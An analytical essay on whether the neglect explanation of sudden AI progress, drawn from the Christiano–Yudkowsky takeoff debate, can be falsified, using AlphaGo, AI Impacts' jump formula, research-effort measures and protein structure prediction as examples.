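# Whether the neglect explanation of AI performance jumps can be falsified

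## What a performance jump is and how neglect came to explain it

AI systems sometimes improve at a task much more, and much faster, than their past record suggested they would. One account, the neglect explanation, is that few people or resources had gone into the task, many more then arrived, and the extra effort produced the sudden gain. Most of the argument is based on Go, a board game that computers had played poorly for decades. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap before. DeepMind kept the match quiet until the following January, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explained how the program worked and noted that such a win had seemed at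 least a decade away. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* gave a similar prior expectation of five to ten years or more before a program could beat the top human players. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul.

There are two ways to read AlphaGo's success. On the first, AlphaGo broke with the usual pattern of progress. A new combination of methods carried a machine past several grades of human skill at once, and the same could happen elsewhere with as little warning. On the second, AlphaGo may simply show what happens when a large laboratory enters a field of hobbyists and small teams. Zen, one of the strongest earlier Go programs, was mostly the work of one Japanese programmer, Yoji Ojima. The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors, and they had Google's computers behind them. According to Google's blog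 post *AlphaGo*, the program lost one game in 500 against the other leading Go programs.

The two readings fit the same match results but differ on what to expect next, especially in crowded fields, where many well-funded people have worked for years on exactly what the record measures. If the second reading is right, jumps in those fields should be rare.

### How to size a jump

A jump needs a trend to jump from. The usual way of measuring one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has gone through the history of ships, bridges, explosives and a good many other technologies in search of sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity, here called a performance jump, as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extending the past trend. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. The arithmetic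 is short:

jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly gain − years since the old record

AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It also calls a jump robust if a researcher examined the earlier data and judged the trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. In a sample the group deliberately weighted toward likely jumps, ten events were both large and robust.

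Strength at games is usually measured in Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected score against each other. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one. Suppose the best program at some board game was rated 1,000 in 2000 and 2,000 in 2020, an average gain of 50 points a year. In 2022 a new program reaches 2,900. The gain of 900 points equals 18 years of progress at the old rate. Since two years have passed, the jump is 16 years, which counts as substantial but is far from large.

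Suppose that half of the earlier gain came after 2015. Someone who takes only those last five years as the trend gets a past rate of 100 points a year. At that rate, the same program represents nine years' progress in two years. That is a jump of seven years, which no longer counts as substantial.

This judgement is unavoidable. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that its researchers decide whether a run of data looks straight or curved, and where the relevant stretch begins. They then take the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch, and reconsider the choice as each new point comes in. These decisions can change the result enormously. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size is expected to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if a steeper, hyperbolic curve is fitted to the same ships.

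The thresholds also come from long histories, and they fit AI a little awkwardly. In a field with thirty years of records and steady improvement, a large jump would have to be more than three times all its progress to date. Disputes about AI mostly concern smaller jumps. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano eventually estimated that DeepMind's later Go programs were about ten years ahead of trend, which is right at the lower threshold.

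The formula counts calendar years, and this matters more to the neglect explanation than any of its other features. If a record stands for a century and is then beaten by a century's worth of progress at once, AI Impacts does not call it a jump, because the idle years cancel the gain. But a field that advances slowly with three part-time programmers and then acquires a laboratory will show a jump, even if each month of skilled work produced as much progress before the laboratory came as after. If the same records were plotted against effort, the jump might shrink or vanish. The neglect explanation is in effect the claim that it would, so it depends on two things that dates alone don't provide: an input measure, which is some count of the effort that went in, and a returns curve, which relates that effort to performance.

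### Why anyone argued about it

People kept arguing about Go for years because of a larger disagreement about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. That disagreement goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected a very sudden one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts this history and explains why the speed matters. In a slow takeoff, people see powerful AI coming, can test their precautions on weaker systems, and have time to win government support. In a fast one, they have to prepare their precautions without that warning or those tests.

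Christiano (2018) took over the gradual side of the debate in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. Applied to AI, this means that a very capable system will come before any incredibly capable one and will already have changed the world a great deal. He made the claim measurable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling now takes roughly 25 years, so even the "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

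The 2018 essay also asked believers in fast takeoff for their best historical examples. Yudkowsky gave his in September 2021, in a written commentary and a long online conversation that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published as a transcript. They included the difference between chimpanzees and humans, the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers, and two examples from recent AI, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. By his account, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shocked specialists whom the first AlphaFold had already surprised.

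AlphaGo suited Yudkowsky's argument because it broke the trend in Go strength even though, as he granted, most of its ingredients were familiar and the real novelty was small. He argued that even if an earlier system had 95% of the technology, one cannot infer that it had nearly the same performance. He thought Christiano's essay relied on that inference repeatedly.

### The neglect reply, and the complaint against it

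Yudkowsky predicted how Christiano would respond if Go strength turned out to follow a smooth curve after accounting for DeepMind's spending. Christiano would say that nothing similar could happen with the most advanced AI, because by then everyone would be spending all they could. Christiano accepted this and divided it into two predictions, both of which are needed to conclude that takeoff will be gradual. The first, the neglect explanation, is that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. The second is that people will spend vast sums on the technologies that lead to powerful AI. One can check the second by watching budgets.

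He put it most plainly a week later, in a published conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress. He said rapid progress at Go had been possible because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He saw a long slog in translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, whereas "you see big jumps in areas where few people work". He added that such jumps usually end at a level of performance that does not matter much, because few people work on things that do not matter much.

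On Christiano's view, a field does not need trillions of dollars to stop being neglected. In the earlier conversation, he had used "pull an AlphaGo" to describe what happens when the best result in a field stops coming from an individual programmer and starts coming from a large laboratory. This threshold is helpfully definite, but it also makes the claim easier to challenge, because many fields already have large laboratories.

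Yudkowsky objected in his commentary that however suddenly a technology arrives, someone will be able to point in hindsight to earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He said of the account that made AlphaGo look normal that "we can always tell stories like that about the past", and he did not recall the AI field announcing a year ahead that professional Go players would be the next to lose. He made the same objection to graphs, saying that "trend lines permit anything" because one can always find, after the event, some line that ends at the actual outcome.

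Strictly, those remarks are about smooth precursors and fitted curves, but the same suspicion applies to neglect. Nearly every success is the first of its kind in some respect, and few people can have been working on that aspect of it.

Christiano could partly answer this. The Go graph he relied on dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and he said that he and others had made these arguments before. He conceded that he did not know the details of how Go strength had responded to spending, and that his view on this was close enough to a retrodiction (an account of a result one already knows) that he should not get much credit for it. He then asked the same of Yudkowsky, who he said should state his predictions beforehand if he wanted to claim that events had vindicated him and embarrassed people like Christiano. They spent much of the rest of the exchange looking for something to bet on. They found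 this hard, but later agreed on a bet about competition mathematics.

### Testable and true

Both men were appealing to falsifiability, an idea that philosophers of science associate with Karl Popper. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day tomorrow would refute it. No dry day could refute "It will rain in Oslo sooner or later", which is almost certainly true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

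A falsifiable claim can become unfalsifiable when people repair it. An ad hoc rescue is a change made to a hypothesis only to save it from a failed prediction, and it yields no new prediction. Not every repair is ad hoc. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He predicted where astronomers should look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. He later proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit to explain why Mercury also strayed from its predicted path. Nobody ever found that planet, but the repair was not ad hoc either, because astronomers could test it by looking.

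Suppose a jump occurs in a field with thousands of researchers and years of heavy spending. Someone who holds the neglect explanation can count the jump as evidence against it, or reply that hardly anybody had been working on the particular technique that won. That reply may well be correct. But it is an ad hoc rescue unless he can also name other techniques that are neglected in the same way and predict that effort spent on them will produce jumps too, so that others can test the prediction.

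Whether the neglect explanation can be tested is a separate question from whether it is true. It could be true of Go, where the one-man program and the twenty-author paper are facts, and that might be enough for a historian of computer Go. But Christiano also uses the explanation to forecast that well-funded AI will improve without jumps, and for that purpose it has to rule out some outcomes. If its defenders would redescribe any crowded field as neglected once a jump had occurred there, the forecast rules out nothing, however well the explanation fits AlphaGo. A more precise version might rule out many outcomes and turn out to be false.

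In a 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky raised AlphaFold 2 as the second of his two AI examples. Christiano replied that he did not know what the program was good for or how large a community had been working on the problem. Without knowing the size of that community, neither man could tell whether the example counted for or against the neglect explanation.

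## Three versions of the claim and what each one rules out

The neglect explanation has three versions, and whether AlphaFold 2 counts against Christiano's claim depends on which one he means. The permissive version is that jumps are more likely in fields where people have spent little. The quantitative version is that a jump is no larger than you would expect from the added effort. The prohibitive version is that crowded fields rarely see jumps on measures people pay for.

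If protein-structure prediction turned out to have been a crowded field in 2020, with results that people would pay for, AlphaFold 2 would count against the prohibitive version and barely affect the permissive one. It would bear on the quantitative version only once someone had worked out how much effort DeepMind added. Christiano made statements of all three kinds in September 2021, sometimes within minutes of each other.

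### What would count against each version

His remark that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them is the permissive version. In the discussion that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, he added that fast local progress is most common where there has not yet been much attention. Since this compares two rates, a single event such as a sudden leap in chip-making can't refute it, just as one smoker who lives to ninety doesn't show that smoking is harmless. A survey could refute it if researchers chose fields without looking at whether they had jumped, sorted them by past effort, and found that the crowded ones jumped as often as the neglected ones. The history of technology that AI Impacts compiled doesn't meet the first condition. Its researchers found jumps of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends they examined, but they had mostly looked where jumps seemed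 likely.

The quantitative version predicts how much scores should rise for a given increase in effort. Suppose every doubling of effort in a field has so far added 100 points to the best score. If a laboratory then multiplies the effort by eight, which is three doublings, the score should rise by about 300. A rise of 300 is consistent with the quantitative version even if it happens within a month. A rise of 900 would count against it, and so would a rise of 300 when nobody had added any effort.

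Christiano had this version in mind when he told Yudkowsky that he would measure progress in Go by how fast Elo improves with time or with research spending. To forecast AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, he would mainly have needed to know exactly how strength relates to spending as the field grew from one programmer to a large team. He thought most reasonable curves would give roughly the right forecast. He may be right, but a forecaster who picks the curve after seeing the result can make 900 points look expected too.

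He states the prohibitive version most clearly when he says that big jumps are rare and get "much much rarer as technologies become more important". He argues that, because of competition, the projects that hold the record in a crowded field have already made the easy improvements. He expected individual AI projects to go from useless to working all the time when somebody mentioned the right training trick, but he didn't expect this to happen to the best system in the field.

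A run of ten-year jumps in machine translation or chip-making, measured by the quality or cost that customers experience, would count against this version of the claim. One such jump would be only weak evidence, because the claim is that these jumps happen rarely, not that they never happen. A jump at Go, or in translation on a measure nobody had been trying to improve, would be no evidence.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a rough base rate. It reported that jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare on "natural and desirable metrics", and that the group had verified around five but had not finished looking. The group's fuller investigation eventually counted 88 jumps of ten years or more, from 63 separate events. Such jumps could still be rare, since turning the count into a rate requires knowing how many fields and years the group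 searched. But neither figure separates crowded fields from neglected ones, and testing the prohibitive version requires that distinction.

The estimate also leaves out measures that go from zero to something. When a company builds its first scooter of a given model, the number of such scooters makes infinitely many years' progress in a day, but that jump has little significance. But the same exclusion would cover distance flown under power in 1903, which is the kind of case Yudkowsky cares about. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

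### Why AlphaGo cannot test the prohibitive version

Imagine a hundred neglected fields and a hundred crowded ones, watched over the same twenty years. Here are three ways the count of jumps might come out, taking 2% as rare and 30% as not:

| Neglected fields that jump | Crowded fields that jump | Permissive version | Prohibitive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | true | false |
| 60 | 2 | true | true |
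| 2 | 2 | false | true |

The top two rows have the same number of jumps in neglected fields but opposite verdicts on the prohibitive version. If Go was neglected, AlphaGo is one of those sixty jumps and fits either row. More examples like it would not help test the prohibitive version, because that requires looking at fields that were not neglected.

The argument for a slow takeoff is about the last years before AI transforms the world, when Christiano expects the field to be far from neglected, so it depends on the prohibitive version. The permissive version implies only that AI is less likely to jump than Go was, and in the top row AI still has a 30% chance of a jump.

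The prohibitive version follows from the quantitative one only if gains follow effort inside crowded fields too. In that case, a crowded field should not jump, because it cannot multiply its effort overnight. But even a perfect fit between spending and strength at Go would not show that gains follow effort in crowded fields.

Christiano had evidence of the right kind. He described translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, all crowded fields, as long slogs. He also expected AI to develop like semiconductors, aircraft, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing, with nuclear weapons at the outer limit of what he found plausible. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them. Christiano answered that he and others had been looking at every example they could find, and he asked for a discontinuous technology other than the bomb. Yudkowsky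 offered the Wright Flyer. Christiano thought it needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry while people made those improvements.

### What would surprise Christiano

In his published conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave a rule of thumb in terms of money. He is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, but not when the result is worth much less than the cost, or even ten times as much if the case was selected because it worked well. So a $100 million programme that led to a $1 billion product would be unremarkable if it was the winner among many attempts, while one that led to a $100 billion product would count against his view. He did not say where between those two values surprise should start.

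AlphaGo doesn't count against the claim on this test, since a program that beats Go champions is worth little commercially, and he guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth little as well. The test suits a claim about measures people pay for, but Yudkowsky objected that when several companies sell a product, their earnings may be much less than the value it creates. He also expected regulators to keep many useful systems off the market for years. A capability could therefore jump without any jump in revenue, and the test would miss it.

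A field can "pull an AlphaGo", in Christiano's phrase, only by moving from a lone programmer to a large laboratory. He estimated the resulting jump at "more like a few years", although a week later his best guess for Go had risen to ten years. A field can make that move only once, so another jump of the same size after several large laboratories have arrived should surprise him, unless the new effort is again many times larger than the old one.

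The most precise conditions came up when Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. Christiano mentioned slow growth of the AI industry, because he was forecasting that it would rise to absurd levels quite fast. Cotra suggested upward breaks in benchmark trends, especially trends that plot performance against model size rather than date. Christiano agreed that any big break of that kind would be significant evidence. His example was a design change that improves a model as much as making it ten times larger would, on a task that looks as if it should be very valuable economically. Plotting against size roughly accounts for spending, because larger models cost more to train.

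Within a couple of minutes, however, he allowed that any given important task might see one such tenfold innovation. He said that many of these signs were about how often something happens, not whether it happens at all. That is consistent with a claim that such innovations are rare. But unless he states how many would be too many, he can accept each new one without giving up the claim.

His last condition concerns spending. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if people went from $100 billion of research and development *ever* to $1 trillion in a single year. This condition is very hard to meet because it compares one year with the whole past. If a field's budget has doubled every year, its total spending so far is about twice last year's budget (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the next budget would have to be twenty times last year's to reach ten times that total. The whole field would then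 be in the position Go was in when DeepMind arrived.

AI has not had a year like that. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now put several hundred billion dollars a year into capital spending, much of it on data centres and chips. They reached that level over several years of steep increases, so even a trillion-dollar year would no longer dwarf everything before it. The condition was also about research spending, not capital spending. Much of the data centres' capacity serves paying customers, and the money that goes into finding better methods is a smaller amount that is harder to see from outside but is certainly far below $1 trillion a year.

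Research effort could still rise sharply while capital spending stayed flat, because a company can switch computers from serving customers to running experiments much faster than it can build new ones. Anyone watching only the construction budgets would then miss the event that Christiano said would change his mind.

### Whether AI research will be crowded when it matters

Even if crowded fields hardly ever jump, this applies to AI only if Christiano's second prediction is right and AI is crowded at the decisive time. He imagined investment so large that the main limit on it would be the supply of skilled people. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had put trillions into research, he said. His spending figures for 2021 were loose. He first estimated perhaps $1 billion a year for the relevant technologies, then ten minutes later said more like $10 billion for AI research,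 plus another $100 billion or so for hardware research.

A week later, the two men named levels of spending that would help distinguish their views. Yudkowsky said that once spending on particular projects to build general AI passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean weakly toward Christiano's view. Spending of $10 trillion would not refute his own view, but he thought it was perhaps twenty times as likely under Christiano's. Christiano estimated around $10 trillion for the whole enterprise, though he admitted that he had already read Yudkowsky's number. He added that a fast takeoff would be significantly more likely if the figure were lower.

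His total included chip manufacturing and large data centres as well as research, so capital spending counts here. That spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, still well short of $10 trillion, but it has grown substantially, as he expected.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that even in a field with a large total investment, the decisive system might sit on some "weird outskirt" where one group could spend $1 billion before anybody else had spent $100 million. He thought AlphaGo had been such a case. Companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no other team of about fifteen people with a corporation's computers was trying to build a similar system. In his reading of history, inventions very often come from areas with too little investment for several groups to be trying the same thing.

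He drew on the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that innovators have to believe in secrets, things that can be found out but that few people yet know. Christiano's premise seemed to him to require an AI field with no large secrets left, in which every approach that would be profitable already has backers. He granted that this could turn out to be true, and even that general AI might come from the approaches already attracting the most investment, but he asked how anyone could be sure of it beforehand. He also doubted that crowding is enough to keep competitors level, since the chipmaker TSMC had a lead over rivals who were also investing billions.

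Christiano said that spending on software in general should not be counted as spending on Go. For the Go analogy to hold, Yudkowsky would have to maintain that few people will be working on the most important capability, not just that they will be looking in slightly the wrong place. Christiano found it hard to believe that few people would work on automating AI research, a capability he thought any technology leading to general AI must at least include. He also doubted that a technique could help with general problem-solving but be useless for everything else people do with machine learning.

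His second answer was that new techniques usually start small and work badly, then attract money as they improve, so an outskirt is no longer neglected by the time it becomes decisive. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies away, but if it sets off 1.001, the reaction grows without further help. A slightly worse reactor therefore can't serve as a weaker version of a working one. Much of the disagreement is about whether the first version of a decisive AI technique will resemble an early aeroplane or a pile of uranium just past that threshold.

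The atomic bomb partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. By Christiano's rough figures, the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of munitions spending, which supports Yudkowsky because the project was a small part of a well-funded field. But it still cost tens of billions of dollars, and the country that built the bomb accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, which Christiano thought was no coincidence. He also thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more dollars for nuclear weapons to deliver significantly more destruction per dollar.

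Budgets are therefore a weaker check on this premise than they appear. Both men can accept that the AI industry spends trillions. They disagree about how that money is spread among approaches. They also disagree about where one field ends and the next begins, since someone may later call any thinly funded area a field of its own.

### Who is failing to predict

Yudkowsky supported his complaint about hindsight with a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated how much computing power a humanlike machine would need, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky had taken 2010 as the date that mattered, but later readers could choose 2030, which would make Moravec seem to have foreseen the pace of AI rather well. Christiano thought the tone of Moravec's book favoured the later date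 anyway, though he agreed that the reasons for caring about the $1,000 computer were not very good.

People can do the same with neglect if they can choose the measure of progress, the curve or the count of effort after the fact. The complaint is fair when someone uses the permissive version to explain a single jump, because that version is compatible with any single jump. It has less force against the conditions Christiano named, because a $100 million project that yields a $100 billion product would be hard to explain away, as would a string of tenfold innovations in language models.

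Christiano complained in turn that Yudkowsky's view, as he understood it, predicted wild events at the end and nothing unusual before, "so I don't know what's prohibited". He offered to bet on the economic value of language models, benchmark scores, wages, robotics, the price of computing, or any other quantity Yudkowsky liked. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think he knew a lot about the period before the end. He also acknowledged that forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee Sedol and that he had not disagreed with them at the time.

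His view could still be true. A seismologist can be right to expect a great earthquake without being able to forecast next week's tremors, but she can't then count last week's tremor as a successful prediction. Christiano took roughly this position, and on those terms he could accept a disagreement that couldn't be tested in the near future.

Yudkowsky did rule out a little. He said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could duplicate itself, including its chips and solar panels, the world would clearly fit Christiano's view and not his. He also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. He thought this had taken less time for Go than for chess. Christiano was eager to bet on that prediction until Yudkowsky worried that they would both infer the same shortening trend from the same data.

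The proposal that came closest to testing the prohibitive version was to bet on a portfolio of trends. Yudkowsky said he would have to bet this way because he could not have known in 2015 that Go in particular would break its trend. Cotra thought this was no obstacle, since the two views must differ on how many trends in a portfolio would break upward. Christiano said he would take the bet if anyone gave him a way to quantify the breaks. They did not draw up a portfolio that day, and their later bet was on a single achievement in competition mathematics.

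## Measuring neglect by people, money, compute and engineering

Settling a bet on a portfolio of trends requires first deciding which fields were crowded. Four obvious measures are the number of people in a field, the money they spend, the computing they use, and the engineering that makes their ideas work. The choice of measure hardly matters for Go before DeepMind, because the field was short of all four. But it matters a great deal for protein structure prediction, the problem that AlphaFold 2 addressed, because that field had many more researchers than DeepMind brought to it and almost no professional engineers.

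### People

The simplest measure is the number of researchers, which can be counted from author lists, conference attendance or contest entries. For academic fields, the data go back decades. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed ways of estimating how research effort turns into progress. For four areas of software, they counted the different people who had published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a public database of academic papers.

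A count of researchers depends on the search terms. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people who had written papers covering both computer vision and deep learning. Their period began in 2012, when most vision researchers were using other methods, so this count starts small and grows very quickly. A count of everyone in computer vision would start much higher and grow more slowly. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures often grow faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a lower base. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of measure and that they had too little data to choose in a more principled way.

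It is easy to count the same people twice in contest entries. In the eighth evaluation of CAPRI, a contest for predicting how proteins bind to one another, 61 groups made predictions and 53 scored them, according to *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* (2025). Those add up to 114, but only 64 groups took part, because most did both. The paper also lists 45 human-run groups in the rounds before AlphaFold and 32 in the rounds after it. Anyone judging effort by headcount would conclude that it fell when much better software arrived.

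Even an accurate headcount gives a student who spends one day a week on a problem the same weight as a full-time specialist. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) suggested counting quality-adjusted research years instead, so that a better researcher's year would count for more. He took the idea from Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick. But it is hard to judge how good researchers are without looking at what they went on to achieve. If a team gets a high weight because it produced a jump, effort will always seem to have risen enough to explain the jump.

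### Money

Budgets partly account for differences in researchers' ability, since better researchers usually cost more. Companies publish their total research spending and governments publish their grants, but they seldom break the totals down by problem, and Google's accounts, for example, don't list spending on Go separately.

Wages also rise, so the same budget buys fewer people each year. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb corrected for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. The result is a number of effective researchers:

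effective researchers = yearly research spending ÷ yearly wage of a skilled worker

Suppose a field spent $100 million in 2000, when a skilled worker earned $100,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 effective researchers. If the field spent $300 million in 2020, when the wage was $150,000, it had 2,000 effective researchers, so effort doubled while spending tripled.

Now suppose a company enters the field, pays 20 people $500,000 each, and spends $20 million on computing. Its $30 million budget adds 200 effective researchers, ten times its headcount. About 67 of those come from salaries, which may reflect unusual skill or just the going rate at rich companies. The other 133 come from spending on computing.

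In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) divides a research budget into the cost of people and the cost of machines. He notes that economists have paid less attention to the machines. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and a shortage at one holds back the rest. Two fields with equal budgets can therefore progress at very different speeds.

Dividing research spending by a wage to estimate the number of researchers also has problems. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but Erdil and colleagues point out that a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. When a field already spends heavily, doubling its budget may also just raise the same people's pay. Any new recruits may be less productive than existing researchers, and dividing by an average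 wage doesn't fully correct for that.

A more basic obstacle is deciding which spending to include. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the price of light, which has a good historical record. They gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they did not know how to add up the research behind them. They reported only the cases in which they felt most confident. Fields with decent data on effort are therefore likely to have unusually clear boundaries, which the AI examples that people argue about may lack.

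### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a project uses, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips multiplied by days. Many AI papers report the compute used for the final training run, so it is often the most precise figure available.

A figure for the final training run can leave out much of a project's computing, as AlphaFold 2 shows. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that they trained the system on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about a week, then refined it for about four more days, which comes to roughly 1,400 core-days. But they also trained a preliminary model, whose predictions they used as extra training data, and the finished system contained five models. The figure also excludes every design they tried and abandoned. Counting only the final run therefore misses the computing used for experiments,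 an input that Erdil and colleagues say is also missed by counting only researchers.

Compute does not measure ideas either. Two teams can use the same chips for the same number of days, and one will do far better because it has a better method. Compute also grows even when a field gets no more attention. Because chips get cheaper, a laboratory with a constant budget uses more compute each year, so a field can look less and less neglected by this measure while its budget and staff stay the same.

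Brundage recommended speaking of several "states of the art" instead of one, because the best result on an ordinary computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster are different achievements. He also wanted researchers to record how much people had adjusted a system by hand to get its result. These records would have provided some data on engineering, the hardest of the four inputs to measure.

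### Engineering

Engineering here means getting an idea to work at full scale, which includes writing fast and reliable code, building tools that let colleagues run many experiments, tuning the system, and keeping a large team working on the same thing. Papers seldom record this work. An author list gives a rough idea of a team's size, but it doesn't distinguish someone who spent four years building the training system from someone who gave advice.

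The free chess program Stockfish has a daily record of engineering attempts, which is rare in other fields. Its volunteers submit changes to a shared testing network called Fishtest, which plays many games to check whether each change makes the program stronger. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as their measure of effort.

Even this record has a large gap. In 2020 Stockfish suddenly became much more efficient when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The technique came from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and a count of Stockfish tests leaves out the work of the shogi programmers who invented it.

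### Whether more input brought more progress

An input measure is useful for the neglect explanation only if progress speeds up when the input rises. Erdil and colleagues tested this by comparing models in which effort affects the pace of progress with models in which it doesn't.

An analysis of the American economy using Bloom and colleagues' count of effective researchers could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If it had none, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 13% of the time. The researcher count and productivity both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

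The results for Stockfish were better, with a corresponding probability of 0.4%. But when the researchers fitted their models to the first four-fifths of the data and tried to predict the rest, including effort improved the predictions only slightly. They also warn that people may put more work into a program when it looks promising. Likewise, a laboratory may enter a field because it looks promising, in which case the field might have been about to jump anyway.

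For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked respondents to estimate how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, funding, work on training data, progress in algorithms, or the fall in the cost of computing. On average, respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as far, and least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. They thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, though individual estimates varied widely.

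This ranking is less informative than it looks. For computing, "half as far" was measured on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had fallen a thousandfold, respondents had to imagine it falling about 32-fold, which is a much greater loss than having half as many researchers. Grace and colleagues also received suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, and think some people may have misunderstood the question. The list left out engineering but included algorithmic progress, which is partly a product of the other inputs.

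### Effort per year and effort so far

One can measure any of these inputs per year or as a total since the field began. In the model that Erdil and colleagues use, progress between two dates depends on the effort accumulated over that period. Christiano's condition about a $1 trillion year compares yearly effort with accumulated effort.

Suppose ten people have worked on one problem for 50 years, and 250 people have worked on another for two. Both problems have received 500 researcher-years. A laboratory then assigns 50 people to each for two years, adding 100 researcher-years. This multiplies yearly effort by six on the first problem and raises it by only 20% on the second, but accumulated effort rises by 20% on both. If performance on the first problem then jumps, someone who measures neglect by yearly effort will say that the neglect explanation predicted it, while someone who uses accumulated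 effort will say that the jump was far too large for the work added.

A simple total also doesn't account for duplication, since people who work at the same time often try the same things. Erdil and colleagues allow for this by raising the effort at each moment to a power, λ, before adding it up. They estimated λ at about 0.4 for Stockfish. With λ = 0.5, ten people working for 50 years count as 50 × √10, or about 158, while 250 people working for two years count as 2 × √250, or about 32. On this measure, the field with 250 people is more neglected.

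### Effort compared with what is at stake

A field can have few researchers in absolute terms, or few relative to the problem's importance. Two hundred researchers who earn $150,000 each cost $30 million a year, which would be generous for a problem whose solution is worth $30 million a year but tiny for one worth $3 billion. Computer Go was neglected in absolute terms, but better Go programs had little practical use, so a handful of programmers may have been about the right number.

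Christiano explains jumps by absolute neglect, but his forecast that AI will be crowded assumes that neglect relative to value doesn't last. If a very valuable problem went unfunded for decades and performance on it then jumped, the jump would fit his explanation but count against his forecast.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods for predicting it in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have only just determined and have not published, so contestants cannot look up the answers.

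The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. According to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (2024), it is the average of four percentages, the shares of the protein within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If those shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%, the score is 77. Random predictions get around 20, and a score above 90 means even the small details are mostly right.

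The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi competed in the 2018 contest and analyzed it in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He writes that for about ten years, scores barely moved on the hardest proteins, those without a similar known structure to copy. Scores began to rise in 2014, as contestants adopted a method based on evolution. The method uses mutation patterns across related proteins, because two amino acids that tend to mutate together are probably close to each other in the folded shape.

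DeepMind entered CASP13 in 2018 and won. AlQuraishi calculated that its advance on the previous best was about 1.8 times the recent average, while the runner-up's was almost exactly average. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blog post about his analysis, gives the rise as 40 to about 58 points. That implies a usual gain of ten points per contest, or five a year. By AI Impacts' formula, the first AlphaFold was a jump of only 1.6 years (18 ÷ 5 − 2).

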